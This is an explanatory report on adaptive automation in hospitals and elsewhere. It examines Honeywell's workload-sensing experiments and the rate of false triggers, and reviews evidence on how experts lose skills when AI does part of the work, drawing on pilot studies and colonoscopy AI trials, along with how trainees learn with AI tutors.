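A larger problem for real use is that the researchers had labelled every message as high or low priority in advance. A hospital would need a way to label messages that nobody has written yet. "The daughter of the man in bed 4 says he isn't himself" may describe the earliest sign of sepsis, even though it looks like a low-priority message.

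This test also cannot show that the sensors were necessary. Messages arrived more than twice as fast in the busy periods, so a program that counted messages might have turned the help on at about the same times. *A Joint Human-Automation Cognitive System to Support Rapid Decision-Making in Hostile Environments* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2005) reports an earlier experiment that is more informative about the sensors. In it, 12 people did over 150% better on memory tasks when gauges determined the timing of messages than when the timing was random. Good timing therefore mattered, but the experiment did not compare the gauges with a simple rule or a button.

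Another Honeywell test, in *Enabling Improved Performance*, found that people and software did better together than either did alone. Participants searched surveillance photographs for enemy soldiers for about 30 minutes. For half of them, software drew yellow boxes around likely targets when their engagement was low. In the last five minutes, people without help were 66.2% accurate, the software alone was 68% accurate, and people with its help were 85% accurate. The researchers had expected attention to fade over the half hour, but average accuracy without help had been about the same at the start, at 65.8%. The software therefore did not seem to help by making up for fatigue, and showing the boxes all the time might have worked just as well.

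### Engineering problems

**Brain signals differ between people and change over time.** Before the field test, Honeywell recorded five to ten minutes of each man's brain activity under low and high workload to train his classifier. *Iterative Experimental Design to Mature Cognitive State Classification Techniques* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2007) concludes that systems need individual measurements and regular new baselines. A ward would have to find time to do this with every nurse, and safe ways to create high workload on purpose.

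Blinks, speech, tense muscles and swaying cables produce electrical noise that can hide the brain's weak signals. Doctors can ask a patient to keep still during a scan, but "you can't tell soldiers to do that", Henry Girolamo of the Army's programme told AFCEA. Honeywell replaced a wired system of 32 electrodes with a wireless cap of six, filtered out noise where it could and discarded data it could not clean.

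Its classifiers were then 70% to 95% accurate in the field test and 83% to 95% accurate in a later test with soldiers on exercises. Calculating these figures required knowing when a person was overloaded. Researchers set the workload in a laboratory, but during the exercises they had to rely on expert observers and soldiers' later accounts, either of which could be wrong.

**The help changes what the sensors measure.** Suppose a system holds back some messages because a nurse is overloaded. The nurse becomes calmer, the sensors register low workload, and the system releases the messages, which overload the nurse again. Mathan, Dorneich and Whitlow describe this problem in *Automation Etiquette in the Augmented Cognition Context*. Brain signals also fluctuate from moment to moment, so a system that responds to every change would keep switching on and off. Averaging over a longer period makes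 the estimate steadier but delays the help.

**The system can hand back control at a bad moment.** Honeywell built a belt that guided soldiers through unfamiliar streets by vibrating on the side they should turn towards. The belt made navigation easier, so a soldier's workload could fall while he was still in an ambush zone. If the system had stopped the guidance because his workload had fallen, he would have been lost.

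Honeywell dealt with both problems by using sensors to start the help but not relying on them alone to end it. The belt kept working until the soldier reached safety. The Scheduler kept holding messages until workload had fallen and the user had pressed a button to confirm reading the deferred ones. On a ward, an AI that has taken over watching a patient's blood pressure should keep watching, even if the nurse seems calm, until the nurse confirms having seen what changed.

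### How often the help comes on by mistake

Suppose that a nurse is overloaded in 5% of minutes, and that a detector is 90% accurate, meaning that it detects 90% of overloaded minutes and correctly classifies 90% of the others. In 1,000 minutes:

- the nurse is overloaded in 50 minutes, and the detector catches 45 of them
- the nurse is not overloaded in 950 minutes, but the detector reports overload in 95 of them
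- the help therefore comes on in 140 minutes, and the nurse needs it in 45 of these, or 32%

About two out of three triggers are false. In an eight-hour shift, the system would help unnecessarily for about 46 minutes and miss two or three minutes of real overload. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that never reported overload would be right 95% of the time.

The same detector would have looked excellent in Honeywell's field test, where busy periods lasted about five minutes and quiet ones about two. If the men were overloaded throughout the busy periods, about 96% of its triggers would have been correct. A buyer should ask how common overload was in the vendor's test and repeat the calculation with the rate expected on an ordinary shift.

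In Honeywell's first evaluation, the gauges led the Scheduler to repeat 72% of the messages that people failed to acknowledge, but also about 24% of those they had acknowledged. Dorneich and colleagues treat 24% as an upper limit on unnecessary repeats, because some people may have acknowledged a message without taking it in.

Requiring two positive readings within the same minute would reduce false triggers. If the errors were independent, the detector would catch 40.5 of the 50 overloaded minutes and report only 9.5 false ones, so 81% of triggers would be correct. But a nurse who is talking or climbing stairs may produce the same misleading signal twice, so the real gain would be smaller.

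Whether false triggers matter depends on what they set off. With 95 false triggers for every 45 correct ones, the help is worth having only if the benefit of a correct trigger is more than about twice the harm of a false one. Delaying a message about discharge forms by a minute probably meets that test. Taking a task away from a nurse who was managing it well may not, because the nurse then has to work out what the machine has done.

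### Are better sensors the answer?

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, argued in *Technology impedances to augmented cognition* that the field could not progress significantly or reach practical use without advances in EEG and other sensors. She wanted researchers to focus on hardware and signal processing.

Honeywell's work partly answers Cummings, because its team got usable signals from people walking around outdoors. But Cummings still has a point, because when overload is rare, even a small error rate makes many of the triggers false. A detector that was 99% accurate would be right in 84% of its triggers instead of 32%, so an accuracy of 70% to 95% is too low for many uses.

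Miller and Dorneich, who had both worked on such systems, objected that augmented cognition researchers had concentrated on measuring the user's state and paid too little attention to how the user could control the help. Better sensors would not solve this, because some tasks ought to be demanding, and a surgeon concentrating hard on an operation may not want the display to change. To distinguish useful concentration from harmful overload, a system also needs information about what the person is trying to do, which the Pilot's Associate inferred from the task.

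Both objections seem right, but the second is easier to act on, because a hospital can't improve an electrode but can insist on an off switch and help that fits the task.

### Help the machine chooses and help the user chooses

In adaptive automation, the machine decides when to change the help. In adaptable automation, the user does.

The main argument for letting the machine decide is that people may be too busy to ask for help. Dorneich and colleagues describe a raid in which a commander kept missing radio messages about a change of plan until another commander grabbed him. The first commander probably would not have stopped to press a button for help either. Mathan and colleagues add that many automated systems need the most instructions when their users are busiest. Sensors might also detect trouble before the person notices it.

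However, the user usually knows more about the situation and is responsible for the result. Miller and Dorneich found that pilots were often unwilling to use an associate system in realistic conditions unless they could control or at least override it. In the helicopter version, a pilot could tell the system he did not intend to attack, so that it would stop trying to help him attack. A machine that changes the display unasked can also confuse people, who must then work out whether a missing message was never sent or is being held by the system. Honeywell's prototype showed an icon whenever it was holding messages.

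Users can share the decision with the machine by approving certain kinds of help in advance, confirming each change with one click, or letting the machine act and undoing what they don't like. Honeywell used the one-click method for medical evacuation requests. When workload was high, the system filled in the request from data it already had, but the user had to check and authorise it.

The best starting point for the ward is probably a button that holds routine messages for ten minutes. Staff would decide beforehand which messages may wait. If nurses forget to use the button, the system could offer to hold messages when it detects several urgent tasks at once. The hospital should add body sensors only if they do better than these simpler versions in a trial. Honeywell's experiments did not include that comparison, so a vendor cannot use them to show that a hospital needs the sensors.

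### Driver monitoring, wearables and chatbots

As of 2026, the most widespread closed loop of this kind is in cars. Since July 2024, European Union rules have required every new car to have a system that warns drowsy drivers, and every newly approved model to have one that warns distracted drivers. Some systems detect erratic steering, while others track the driver's eyes and head with a camera.

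Driving suits this approach better than a hospital ward does. It is much easier to define whether a driver is looking at the road than whether a nurse is overloaded, and the system usually responds with a warning, which leaves the driver in control. Long stretches of normal driving still make false warnings likely.

Eye trackers and smartwatches are much easier to wear than an electrode cap, but their signals are still hard to interpret. Pupils respond to light as well as effort, and a nurse's heart rate rises on the stairs. Pilot studies disagree about whether variation in the time between heartbeats tracks mental workload. These sensors may be more useful where nobody has to act on a single reading. Aviation Today's *Empathetic Avionics* (2005) suggested using augmented cognition to evaluate display designs and assess student pilots. A hospital could similarly average readings from 20 nurses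 to find out which of two screens is more tiring, and one nurse's false reading would have little effect on the result.

A language-model assistant can try to infer a user's state without special sensors. Someone who asks the same question three times, makes more typing errors than usual or starts replying in single words may be tired or confused. The mouse's success in the 2003 experiment is a reason to take such behaviour seriously. But single-word replies may also come from an expert in a hurry, and an assistant that responds by simplifying its answers could leave out detail the expert needs. Asking "Would you like a shorter answer?" would be safer, because the user can correct a wrong guess with one word and the assistant does not have to claim to know how the user feels.

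### Who sees the readings

A system that measures workload to help people can also be used to judge them. In Honeywell's last round of tests, the system reported soldiers' mental state to their commander instead of adjusting the help they received. St. John and colleagues suggested that a future command system might give a task to whichever operator had the most spare mental capacity. That could prevent overload, but it would also give more work to anyone who stayed calm. Staff who expected this would have a reason to look busy, which would make the readings less reliable.

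Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not count fatigue as an emotion, so a company may monitor lorry drivers for fatigue. Mental overload is harder to classify, because the same signals can indicate effort, stress or fear.

EU rules forbid the warning systems in cars from passing the driver's data to third parties and require them to delete it immediately after processing. Other workplaces could adopt similar rules. A hospital, for example, could keep each nurse's readings on the nurse's own device and send nothing to managers. It should also let nurses refuse the sensors without losing the message button, since otherwise they would have to accept monitoring to get help.

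## Keeping experts' skills when AI does part of the work

A system that takes over tasks whenever a nurse is overloaded also removes the nurse's practice at working under pressure. Any AI that regularly does part of a job similarly reduces people's practice at that part. Bainbridge warned that operators would lose skills this way, but to prevent it, a hospital also needs to know which skills fade, how fast, and which ones it can do without.

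### How skills fade

Most of the numbers on skill loss come from people who learned to do something and then stopped completely. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles. People had lost almost nothing immediately after training, but after more than a year without practice, their performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person was then doing worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training.

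A larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 457 reports on skills that involve movement. People who didn't use a skill lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training in about 6.5 months, and half of the speed in about 13 months. For example, if training raised a doctor's success rate at inserting a breathing tube from 50% to 90%, the rate would fall to about 70% after six and a half months without inserting one. Some losses are much larger. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in it.

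Skills that depend on thinking usually fade faster than physical ones. In *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, people lost most on tasks with moderate mental demands and little physical work, and least on tasks with strong physical demands and little thinking. Fixed sequences, such as preflight checks, also fade faster than continuous activities such as steering, possibly because a few minutes of steering include hundreds of small corrections, while going through a checklist practises each step only once.

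Overlearning, or continuing to practise a task after you can already do it, appears to be the best protection against losing a skill. It makes the skill more automatic, so it takes less concentration, and it gives people confidence that helps under stress. Arthur and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who overlearned how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun forgot less of the procedure. Experts have overlearned the core of their work over thousands of cases, so they should lose it more slowly than recent trainees.

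These averages can't predict how much an expert will lose by working with AI. In the 1998 analysis, 88% of the results came from laboratories, and the people in it had stopped practising. An endoscopist, a doctor who examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, still does so all day when software is helping. But the research does suggest that a hospital should worry more about its staff losing judgement than dexterity.

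### Why people do not notice

A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day with AI can get out of practice without realizing it, unlike someone who hasn't driven for five years. The work feels familiar, and the results stay good because the AI catches what the radiologist would have missed.

The way people use AI can also make them overestimate what they remember. Arthur and colleagues found that forgetting appeared smaller when people had to recognise the right answer than when they had to recall it. Approving a correct diagnosis from an AI is mostly recognition, so a doctor may find every suggestion obvious and still be unable to produce half of them without help.

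### What happened to pilots

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. They averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, but only two ever practised with the autopilot and the other flying aids all off.

The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. During the arrival, they went off course in one of 48 assignments when flying without aids. They strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 15% of assignments, compared with 8% when the autopilot was flying. They had more trouble in the busiest phase, a missed approach, when a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. In one hand-flown condition, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments.

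The pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. The researchers took away the computer that normally follows the route, and the pilots had to navigate with radio beacons and charts. All 16 had learned to do this, but none had practised it recently. Fifteen tuned the first beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. They made their serious errors when they had to work out where they were and what came next:

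- 4 did not set the final approach course printed on the chart
- 7 misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, by two miles or more
- 3 descended below the minimum safe height
- 6 flew the wrong heading afterwards

Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of the errors the researchers were counting.

The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that normally reports failures. All 16 pilots noticed the altimeter behaving oddly, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 of the 16 followed them until the stall warning went off, which meant the wings were about to lose lift. Half the pilots triggered that warning four or more times.

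A researcher periodically asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were on something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew without aids. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their reasoning skills if they follow along with the computer and lose them if they let it work alone. This is plausible, but the study had no earlier measure of the pilots' skills, so some may never have been good at these tasks. The correlation could also mean that inattentive people make more mistakes with or without automation.

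### Air France 447

The false airspeed readings in the simulator resembled those in a real accident. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The sensors recovered in about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

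French investigators found in their final report, published in 2012, that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, where an aircraft responds differently, or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. That is closer to a failure to acquire skill than to deskilling, although people often describe this accident as a case of pilots who had forgotten how to fly. The warnings were also confusing, because the stall alarm stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. More practice might have saved the flight, but practising ordinary landings by hand would not have covered this situation.

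### Accountants after the software had gone

Office workers can lose skills in the same way. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a company that had stopped using software for managing fixed assets, such as machines and buildings. Its accountants had left this work to the software and found that they could no longer do tasks that had once been routine, so they had to rebuild the knowledge. This case study of one organisation can't show how much skill the accountants had lost, because nobody had tested them before the software arrived. It does show how a company may discover such a loss only after the software is gone, since nobody had a reason to check whether the accountants could do the work before then.

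### Colonoscopy as the main test

Colonoscopy is the best place to look for signs that AI erodes doctors' skills, because doctors already count what they find. They usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done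 more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). If the fall was real and due to the AI, then in about 60 of every 1,000 patients, doctors were missing adenomas they would previously have found.

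In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors, who had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after they stopped. The odds ratio between the first and last periods was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Three of the six improved and three got worse. The less experienced doctors showed no clear change between the first and last periods either.

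Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) put AI in half the examination rooms of one Japanese hospital for three years (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*). They tracked each group of doctors with a running total that rose when detection was better than a target and fell when it was worse. Doctors whose detection rates started at 25% or more improved even in the rooms without AI, while the others showed no significant change there.

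| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | One hospital's doctors, without novices |
| Colonoscopies compared | 795 before AI, 648 after | 1,075 before AI, 1,045 after | 2,356 without AI, 2,356 with it |
| When doctors worked unaided | On AI-off days, while using AI on other days | After the AI had gone | In rooms without AI, while using AI in others |
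| What counted | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one growth of 5 mm or more, by the doctor's estimate | At least one adenoma |
| Length of study | 6 months | About 3½ years | 3 years |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% before, 27.2% after | No decline |
| Main weakness | Patients and caseload changed when the AI arrived | Few doctors; smaller growths left out | Doctors may have improved anyway |

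### Why the Polish result may be wrong

In the Polish study, workload changed as well as the use of AI. The national screening programme stopped on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed time to see people from the waiting list. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap.

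The patients also differed. The later group had a higher proportion of men, which should have raised detection, but was slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The researchers adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from the rest. They didn't know the reason for the patient's visit in 35% of the earlier cases and 40% of the later ones.

On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than on AI-off days in the same months but less than the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. This makes the explanation less certain. Their own searching may have become so much worse that the AI could not make up for it, or detection may have fallen on both kinds of day because the new patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were busier.

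The number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or by about 20%, and the detection rate fell by about 21%. Margondai and colleagues also object that the first decline was not statistically significant, but it agrees with the second and merely has a wider margin of error. Their objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, whose detection did not significantly decline either and stayed at about six per 100 examinations. However, there were few of these, and they are often large and easier to see.

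### Why the Norwegian result does not settle it

The Norwegian trial has more colonoscopies per doctor, but it would probably miss some kinds of deskilling because it left out growths smaller than 5 mm. Sánchez notes that in a randomised trial of AI for colonoscopy, the extra adenomas detected were smaller than 10 mm, and many were 5 mm or less. Doctors who rely on AI mainly to find tiny growths may get worse at finding those while still noticing larger ones.

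The AI also made no clear difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while they were using it. They may have largely ignored it, in which case they had little reason to lose any skill. The odds ratio of 0.93 is also not adjusted for a change in the patients. The share of the experienced doctors' patients who were returning for a check after an earlier growth or cancer fell from 11% before the AI to 8% afterwards. About half of these returning patients had another growth, so the change could explain part of the small decline.

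In the Japanese study, doctors may have improved over the three years for many reasons, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. The patients seen in rooms with AI may also have differed from those seen in rooms without it. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, which the research team attributes mainly to unmeasured differences in its *Reply to Henry and East* (2026). An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), adds that some of the researchers had developed the AI.

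### How far the numbers disagree

The confidence intervals for Poland (0.53 to 0.89) and Norway (0.76 to 1.12) overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. An odds ratio of 0.80, for example, fits both and would mean a fall from 28.4% to about 24%.

Overlap alone doesn't prove that two results agree, so it helps to compare them directly:

Polish odds ratio / Norwegian odds ratio = 0.69 / 0.93 = 0.74

The 95% confidence interval for this comparison runs from about 0.54 to 1.03. It barely includes 1, so chance could explain the difference. The calculation also treats two different outcomes, an adenoma and a growth of at least 5 mm, as the same.

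The finding of "no significant change" in Norway is compatible with either a decline or a small rise. The lower end of the interval, 0.76, would take the experienced doctors from 28.3% to about 23%, a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland, and the upper end would take them to almost 31%. In their published reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say they designed it to generate hypotheses and call for trials to test whether the effect is genuine. That is a fair description of the evidence, which gives hospitals reason to measure their doctors' unaided performance but not to assume that it is getting worse.

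### Lost ability or less effort

The Polish doctors had decades of practice and still did almost half their colonoscopies without AI. Research on skill decay gives little reason to expect such doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma within three months. If the AI did cause the fall, it is more likely that they searched less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it.

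This would also help explain the difference between the countries. A Polish doctor who worked without AI one day might have had it again the next, and could easily have kept the habit of waiting for a box to appear on the screen. The Norwegian doctors knew that the AI was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

When a doctor misses an adenoma, the hospital needs to know whether the cause was lost skill or inattention, because the remedies differ even though the harm to the patient is the same. Doctors who have lost skill need practice, but a minimum inspection time might help those who are making less effort, as might telling them their detection rates on days without AI.

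Researchers could distinguish reduced effort from lost ability in several ways. If the problem is effort, performance should recover almost immediately when doctors learn that someone will review their work, whereas lost ability should return only with practice. Recordings would also help show why doctors miss growths. A doctor who looks directly at a growth and passes over it may have trouble recognizing it, while one who never brings that part of the bowel into view has searched badly. A good trial would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have them all work unaided and measure how well they detect growths and how they search.

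Such a trial would also show how much AI helps. Most trials compare examinations with and without AI after doctors have started using it. In Poland, this comparison shows a gain of about 3 percentage points with AI (25.3% against 22.4%), but 25.3% is about 3 points lower than the rate before doctors started using AI. A hospital should therefore measure how well its staff perform before it introduces AI, because it can't do so afterward.

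### Which skills can lapse

People have safely given up many skills, such as calculating square roots on paper, which few accountants can do. According to Margondai and colleagues, meta-analyses of classroom studies even found that calculators improved students' skills.

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make this case for medicine. They distinguish losing a skill from "skill reallocation", in which people practise one part of a task less because a tool does it reliably, and attend more to other parts. An endoscopist with AI might spend less effort watching for growths and more on cleaning the bowel wall and looking behind its folds. They consider this reallocation dangerous only if the hospital does not preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is unavailable or misleading.

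They go too far in saying that the Polish study shows reallocation already happening, because the researchers did not measure what doctors did with the attention they saved. The doctors may not have used it for anything useful. In a letter printed with theirs, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors using AI moved their eyes less over the bowel wall. They worry that doctors are looking for the AI's marks instead of growths, and will miss kinds that the AI detects poorly, such as the flat growths called serrated lesions.

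Surgeons now remove most gallbladders through small cuts, using a camera, and younger surgeons have done few open operations, which use one large cut. Patients recover faster from the newer operation, and it would be wrong to give them a worse one just to keep surgeons in practice. But in a small share of cases, bleeding or scar tissue forces the surgeon to switch to open surgery partway through, and those are usually the hardest cases. A hospital can let most of its surgeons lose some skill in open surgery only if someone who has kept that skill can arrive in time.

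To decide which skills to keep, a hospital can ask two questions about each:

1. **Would someone need it if the AI failed?** Consider how soon they would need it and whether the work could wait.
2. **Does someone need it to judge whether the AI is right?** If so, they need it every day, even if the AI never breaks down.

The skill can lapse if the answer to both questions is no. Otherwise, somebody has to keep it, though not necessarily everybody.

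| Skill | Needed if the AI fails? | Needed to judge the AI? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up a patient's risk score in one's head | No, a paper chart will do | No | Let it lapse and keep the chart |
| Suspecting sepsis from how a patient looks | Yes, within minutes | Yes | Every nurse keeps it |
| Spotting growths in the bowel | Sometimes, though many examinations could wait | Yes | Every endoscopist keeps it |
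| Typing a discharge summary | Yes, but slowly is good enough | No | Let speed lapse |
| Reviewing a patient's stay for missed tests | Yes | Yes | Every doctor keeps it |
| Switching to open surgery | Yes, immediately | Not applicable | A few surgeons keep it and are always on call |

The table lists typing a discharge summary separately from reviewing the patient's stay because only the typing can safely lapse.

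### Scheduled work without AI

The most obvious remedy is to switch the AI off regularly. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend doing this in routine work or in simulation, and keeping separate records of performance with and without AI. Nobody has yet shown in a trial that switching the AI off preserves experts' skills.

The colonoscopy studies give some indirect, mixed evidence on whether regular practice without AI protects skill. The Polish centres did almost half of their examinations without AI, but detection in those examinations still fell. The Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not fall. If the Polish fall was due to lower effort, practice without AI will not solve the problem unless doctors also get feedback on what they missed.

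Working without AI may also leave some patients worse off. In the trial of 685 patients described earlier, AI raised adenoma detection by about 14 percentage points. If a hospital's doctors gained that much from AI, every 100 colonoscopies they did without it would leave about 14 more patients with an undetected adenoma. The experienced doctors in Norway showed no clear gain from AI, so working without it might make almost no difference to their patients. A hospital should find out how much AI helps its own staff before choosing how much work they do unaided.

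For work with images or records, an option that takes fewer resources is for the doctor to answer before seeing the AI's answer, perhaps in one case in ten. The doctor gets practice and immediate feedback, and the patient still gets the AI's check. Researchers have mainly tested how this order affects decisions, not how it affects skills over months or years.

### Simulation and mental practice

Simulation lets people make mistakes without hurting anyone, and it can include emergencies that they might otherwise face only once in a career. Arthur and colleagues report that how realistic a simulator looks may matter much less than whether the trainee has to do what the real job requires. Casner and colleagues similarly cite evidence that programs on an ordinary computer might be enough to maintain pilots' reasoning skills.

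The content of the practice matters more. In the study of pilots, those who said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments handled the failures no better than those who did not. With so few pilots, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures and that pilots learn those instead of learning to investigate a strange one. A ward that rehearses the same computer breakdown every spring may have the same problem. The ward should vary the failures, include some in which the AI keeps running but gives wrong answers, and not tell staff in advance which kind to expect.

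Mental practice, or rehearsing a task in the mind, requires almost no resources. Arthur and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that it helped with both physical and mental skills, but more with mental ones. A pilot can work out when the descent should begin before looking at the computer's answer, and a nurse can guess a patient's risk score before opening it. This also helps them follow along with the machine, which may explain why some pilots did better than others. But Casner and colleagues doubt that people can keep their thoughts on a system that rarely fails, so a hospital shouldn't rely on staff remembering to practice this way.

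### Rotation

A hospital can also rotate staff through periods of work without AI, or assign a few people to stay expert at working without it. Longer periods might work better than alternating days, because staff can't put off a careful search until the AI returns. The Norwegian results are consistent with this idea, but the trial did not compare schedules.

Rotation can erode skills as well as preserve them. Tatel describes doctors who felt less capable of complex procedures after time away for research or military service. A surgeon who spends six months on a ward to maintain one set of skills may lose another. Concentrating a rare skill in a few people avoids this and gives each more practice, but the hospital depends on those people being available.

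### What aviation recommends

Aviation has the longest experience with rules for maintaining skills. Casner and colleagues explain that American pilots who fly by instruments, which takes more mental work, must not go more than six months without practice, while those who fly by sight without passengers can wait almost two years. The limits reflect 1970s research in which pilots who had not flown for four months kept most of their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight.

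Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration has also urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, and it issued fuller guidance in 2022. This advice is sensible, but there is little direct evidence of how well it works. Hand flying could also exercise the wrong skills. Pilots often switch off the autopilot but leave on the flight director, a display that shows them how to move the controls. Casner and colleagues think this is probably not enough to maintain pilots' skill at reading their instruments, and it gives them no practice at navigating if the computer is still following the route.

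A hospital would make the same mistake if it hid the AI's recommendation but left its summary of the patient on the screen. The nurse would still make the final choice, but would get no practice at finding the important facts. Before switching anything off, the hospital should decide which step it wants people to practise, then remove all the AI's help with that step.

### A practice schedule

The pooled research gives a rough guide to how often people should practice a skill they hardly ever use. If half of the gain from training disappears in 6.5 months, and the loss is steady, a quarter disappears in a little over three months. A hospital that wants its staff to keep more than three quarters of the gain would therefore need to arrange practice about every three months. Experts who have overlearned a skill can probably wait longer, and skills that are mostly mental may need practice sooner.

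For a hospital with AI for sepsis and colonoscopy, a first schedule might look like this:

| Skill | Practice | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Suspecting sepsis | The nurse records an estimate before seeing the AI's | Two patients a shift |
| Spotting growths in the bowel | The endoscopist marks recorded videos without AI, then sees what specialists found | Monthly |
| Noticing that the AI is wrong | Staff work through cases that include unannounced errors | Every three months |
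| Running the ward without AI | The whole team works a simulated shift with every AI tool off | Every three months |
| Switching to open surgery | The surgeons on call rehearse on a simulator and assist at open operations | Every three months |

No trial has tested these intervals, so the hospital should adjust them based on how nurses perform. If nurses do as well after six months as after three, it can halve the number of drills. If they do badly every time, practising more often may help, but the hospital should also check whether the drill resembles the real work. It should schedule this practice in paid time, because a nurse with four sick patients will skip any exercise that can be postponed.

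## Training newcomers who have AI from the start

A practice schedule can only maintain skills that people already have. A trainee endoscopist who has always worked with AI boxes marking possible growths on the screen may never learn to find them alone. This is harder to notice than deskilling because the trainee has no earlier unaided score to compare with.

### Performance and learning

Performance is how well someone does during practice, with whatever help they have, while learning is what they can still do later without that help. Good work is at least a rough sign of learning when people practise alone, but it is a much weaker sign for people using an AI that can do the work. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted in Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), describes such people as "basically borrowing skills from the AI".

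People learn through effort, errors and feedback. Suppose a medical student has to decide whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. The student must recall what pneumonia looks like and search for it, and recalling it makes it easier to remember next time. If the student says pneumonia and the answer is heart failure, the error shows which signs the student confused, and feedback can correct that specific belief. A student who sees the answer first has no guess to correct. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of research, warns that AI can harm the development of reasoning when it lets students skip this effort.

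Some difficulties teach nothing useful, though. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. In a pilot, people without AI lost time on Python syntax unrelated to the library, so the researchers gave everyone syntax hints in the main study. A trainer can similarly let AI remove obstacles that are not part of the skill.

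### What happens when the help goes away

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two AI tutors on nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised it and then took an exam on similar problems without help. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with only their books and notes, with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, or with a GPT-4 tutor with guardrails.

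An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the guarded tutor's instructions. The tutor had to ask students what they had tried, start with the smallest useful hint, and never give the full solution. Teachers also gave it the correct answer to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

| Average score, adjusted for earlier grades | No AI | Plain chatbot | Guarded tutor |
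|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam, without help | 32% | 27% | 32% |

The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores unchanged. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by about half and lowered exam scores by about a sixth. A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both tools very successful.

The students also misjudged the effects. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

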